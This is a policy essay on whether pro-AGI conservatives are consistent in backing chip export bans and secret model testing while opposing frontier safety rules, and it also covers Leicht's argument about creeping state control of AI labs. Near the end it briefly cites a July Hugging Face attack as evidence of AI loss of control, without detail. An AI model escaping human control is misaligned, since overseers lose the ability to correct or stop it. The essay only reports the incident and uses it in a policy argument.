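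The June controls are a hard case for this argument, because officials disclosed no foreign attack. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this. If the report is true, the controls look much more like defense. If it isn't, officials were guarding against anyone who might misuse an American product, and by that standard almost any safety rule could count as defense. Biden also based the reporting duties he imposed on national defense. Conservatives who rejected his claim need a better reason to accept Trump's than an official's appeal to security.

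Another defense distinguishes helping companies from restricting them. A faster permit or a briefing about foreign spies leaves a company free to do everything it could do before, while a precautionary rule takes some of its choices away. Someone can therefore oppose such rules because they restrict companies and still support the help.

This principle works well for power plants and security briefings, but not for chip controls, which forbid sales that Nvidia wants to make. A ban sometimes leaves more chips for American buyers, but the controls apply even when chips are not scarce. In the Washington Examiner, Jon Decker followed the principle more strictly and opposed both disclosure laws and chip export bans. Most conservatives who expect AGI soon are unwilling to apply it that strictly.

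Hammond argues that a person can support rules for the few companies able to build the most dangerous models and still want broad deregulation, because those rules leave the rest of the economy alone.

SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with this position, because it also covered only a few companies and many conservatives still opposed it. Their other objections included its liability provisions and the fact that a single state was acting. Those are reasons to write a better law in Congress, but not to reject safety rules for frontier labs altogether. Hammond has been fairly consistent, since he endorsed testing at the same cost threshold in 2024 and the FRONTIER Act in 2026.

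Overseeing only a few labs can also favor them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had previewed its rules to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. The tech right usually warns that regulation will help large companies in this way.

The last defense is that people who fear big government should support modest measures early, because a frightened government may seize sweeping powers after a disaster. Early measures make a disaster less likely and give officials alternatives to panic if one happens. Winter and Bullock develop a version of this argument in *Radical Optionality*. They want the government to build expertise, collect information from labs, protect whistleblowers and develop the ability to test models, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost,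 with very little burden on AI companies.

In June 2026, Trump's modest, voluntary order came ten days before the harshest action any administration had taken against an AI model. This seems to count against the argument, but the testing program did not exist yet, so it could hardly have prevented anything. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) argues that the government used emergency controls and private pressure because it had no trusted way to evaluate a model and no proportionate remedies. On that reading, the modest measures came too late. The argument is most convincing for measures that give officials knowledge, such as more staff for CAISI, and weaker for early access to models, which also gives officials a chance to delay their release.

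### If forecasts justify chip bans, why not safety rules?

None of these defenses covers the whole position, so critics can still call it inconsistent. Conservatives who expect AGI soon use that forecast to justify banning chip sales and secretly testing models, but many of them oppose safety rules on the grounds that nobody can predict the technology well enough to regulate it. If the forecast is too uncertain to justify safety rules, it should also be too uncertain to justify sales bans and secret tests.

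In his account of the June controls, Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model only if it gives an adversary something new and controlling any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic in effect argued for the narrower approach when it said that other public models could do what Fable 5 did. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for the broader one, because a government can't take back an ability that has spread, and by the time it has proof it may be too late. Wiener defended SB 1047 in much the same way.

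Conservatives who dislike expansive regulation should prefer rules that cover only the danger a model adds to the tools already available, since nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call dangerous. But judging that added danger takes great expertise, and Hoefer expects officials to drift toward regulating any dangerous ability because that is easier to administer. SB 1047 was narrower in one respect, in that it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without using a frontier model.

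Libertarians would resolve the tension by dropping the security measures that restrict companies. The R Street Institute warned that any later administration could use export controls against an inconvenient company without having to show actual harm. The libertarian position is consistent, but it means either accepting the public release of models that can attack hospitals or trusting companies to hold them back.

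Critics who care more about safety would keep oversight but change its legal basis. One complained in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration had chosen "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser nearly reversed the usual conservative position, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading but that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition. Chinese labs' complaints about chip shortages suggest that export controls can at least slow those labs down.

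Supporters of chip bans usually reply that China is a known adversary beyond the reach of American courts. That difference is real, but it explains only the part of the policy aimed at foreign countries.

A better reply is that officials should be cautious about steps nobody can undo and wait for evidence about the rest. Nvidia can't recall a chip after shipping it to China, and no lab can recover stolen weights. By contrast, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. A conservative could use this principle to support chip controls and lab security while opposing licenses for most models that run on a company's own servers.

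But the principle would also require some safety rules. A company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so there is a strong case for testing the most capable models before their weights become public. That makes the reported exemption for lower-cost open models hard to defend, unless those models are too weak to be dangerous. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, switching it off the next day would not undo the damage. Ball already makes an exception for biology, so his views fit the principle better than the administration's policy does.

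Refusing to pass safety laws has a further drawback for people who distrust the state. Just Security pointed out that unless the government will consider broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue private orders to individual companies. With a published law, a lab would at least know what it had to do.

### Leicht's "Locked Down"

Anton Leicht thinks security controls will keep spreading even if hardly anyone wants the final result. In *Locked Down*, an essay written the day after the White House refused to publish its framework, he argues that governments have always tried to control technology that threatens their monopoly on force, and that AI is easier to control than most. AI depends on huge data centers and on companies that need the government's goodwill. A state can also use AI to watch for competing AI projects, whereas it could not use a printing press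 to stop other people from printing.

Leicht expects this to happen in small steps. Officials ask to be involved in a release, and the lab agrees because it fears something worse or is alarmed by its own model. Once the NSA regularly sees models before release, an official can delay one by taking a little longer to test it. Worries about distillation or theft lead to further restrictions. Each restriction may begin as overreach and be partly reversed after protests, but some of it remains. In the end, a president could use export law and the Defense Production Act to turn a private lab into something close to a government body.

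If Leicht is right, conservatives could hold consistent beliefs and have good reasons for supporting each security measure, yet defeat their own purpose by ending up with the powerful state they fear.

The record since June partly supports Leicht. Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5, but labs now have good reason to consult the government before releasing a frontier model. In November, however, the Commerce Department repealed Biden's export control on model weights, which Leicht's theory would not predict. The period is also short and included an unusually alarming event, the hacking of Hugging Face.

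Leicht considers the dangers real and doesn't think critics can stop the process by denying them. He would rather divide the power. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and outside evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models. He also likes the idea of an investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident but cannot regulate. He thinks people who want faster AI development and people who worry about safety could agree on much of this, since neither group trusts the security agencies to decide alone.

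His remedies would also make the conservative position more coherent. A published standard, civilian testers and a right to appeal would address much of the criticism of the June controls while keeping the power to stop a dangerous model. But the result would openly be safety regulation, and conservatives would have to defend it as such.

### Inconsistency or a change of mind

People who opposed a policy in 2024 and support it in 2026 may be responding to new evidence rather than being inconsistent. If so, they should be able to name that evidence, and they should apply it to similar cases too.

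The administration could plausibly cite the British government's tests of Mythos as new evidence. CIO Dive reported that the model's debut upended the White House's thinking. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the June order a "course correction" but said it could not undo years wasted on dismantling cyber defenses.

But the administration has not admitted to changing its mind. In its fact sheet on the June order, it still praised Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies", although the Congressional Research Service found some of the tasks in the two orders similar. Politicians rarely concede that a predecessor was partly right, so this may reveal little about what officials privately believe.

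Hammond's position is easier to defend as consistent, because he was already asking for oversight of the labs in 2023. He was glad that Trump signed the order and worried less than Ball that it would turn into licensing, though he wanted CAISI, not an intelligence agency, to lead the testing. Ball did change his mind, and his reasons are on record. He supported SB 53 after reasoning models improved faster than he had expected, and by 2026 he wanted Congress to require audits. He also opposed the secret tests, so he can't be accused of accepting forecasts as a reason for secret tests but not for safety rules.

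Sacks's position is harder to defend as consistent. In May he opposed a voluntary 90-day review, reportedly because it might work like licensing, and in June he defended an order that removed a model from the market. He could reply that the June case involved a specific danger, which he compared to a working cyberweapon, but Anthropic disputed the danger, and Sacks had earlier praised OpenAI for widely releasing a model he considered about as capable as Mythos. A belief that AGI is near doesn't explain his position either, since he had dismissed predictions of a rapid takeoff.

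The administration has also acted unevenly on its new evidence. After Mythos, it set up reviews for models that are good at hacking. The Hugging Face attack in July provided evidence about loss of control that was at least as direct as the British tests' evidence about hacking. By early December, the White House had responded to it with voluntary audits, and Congress had not passed a law.
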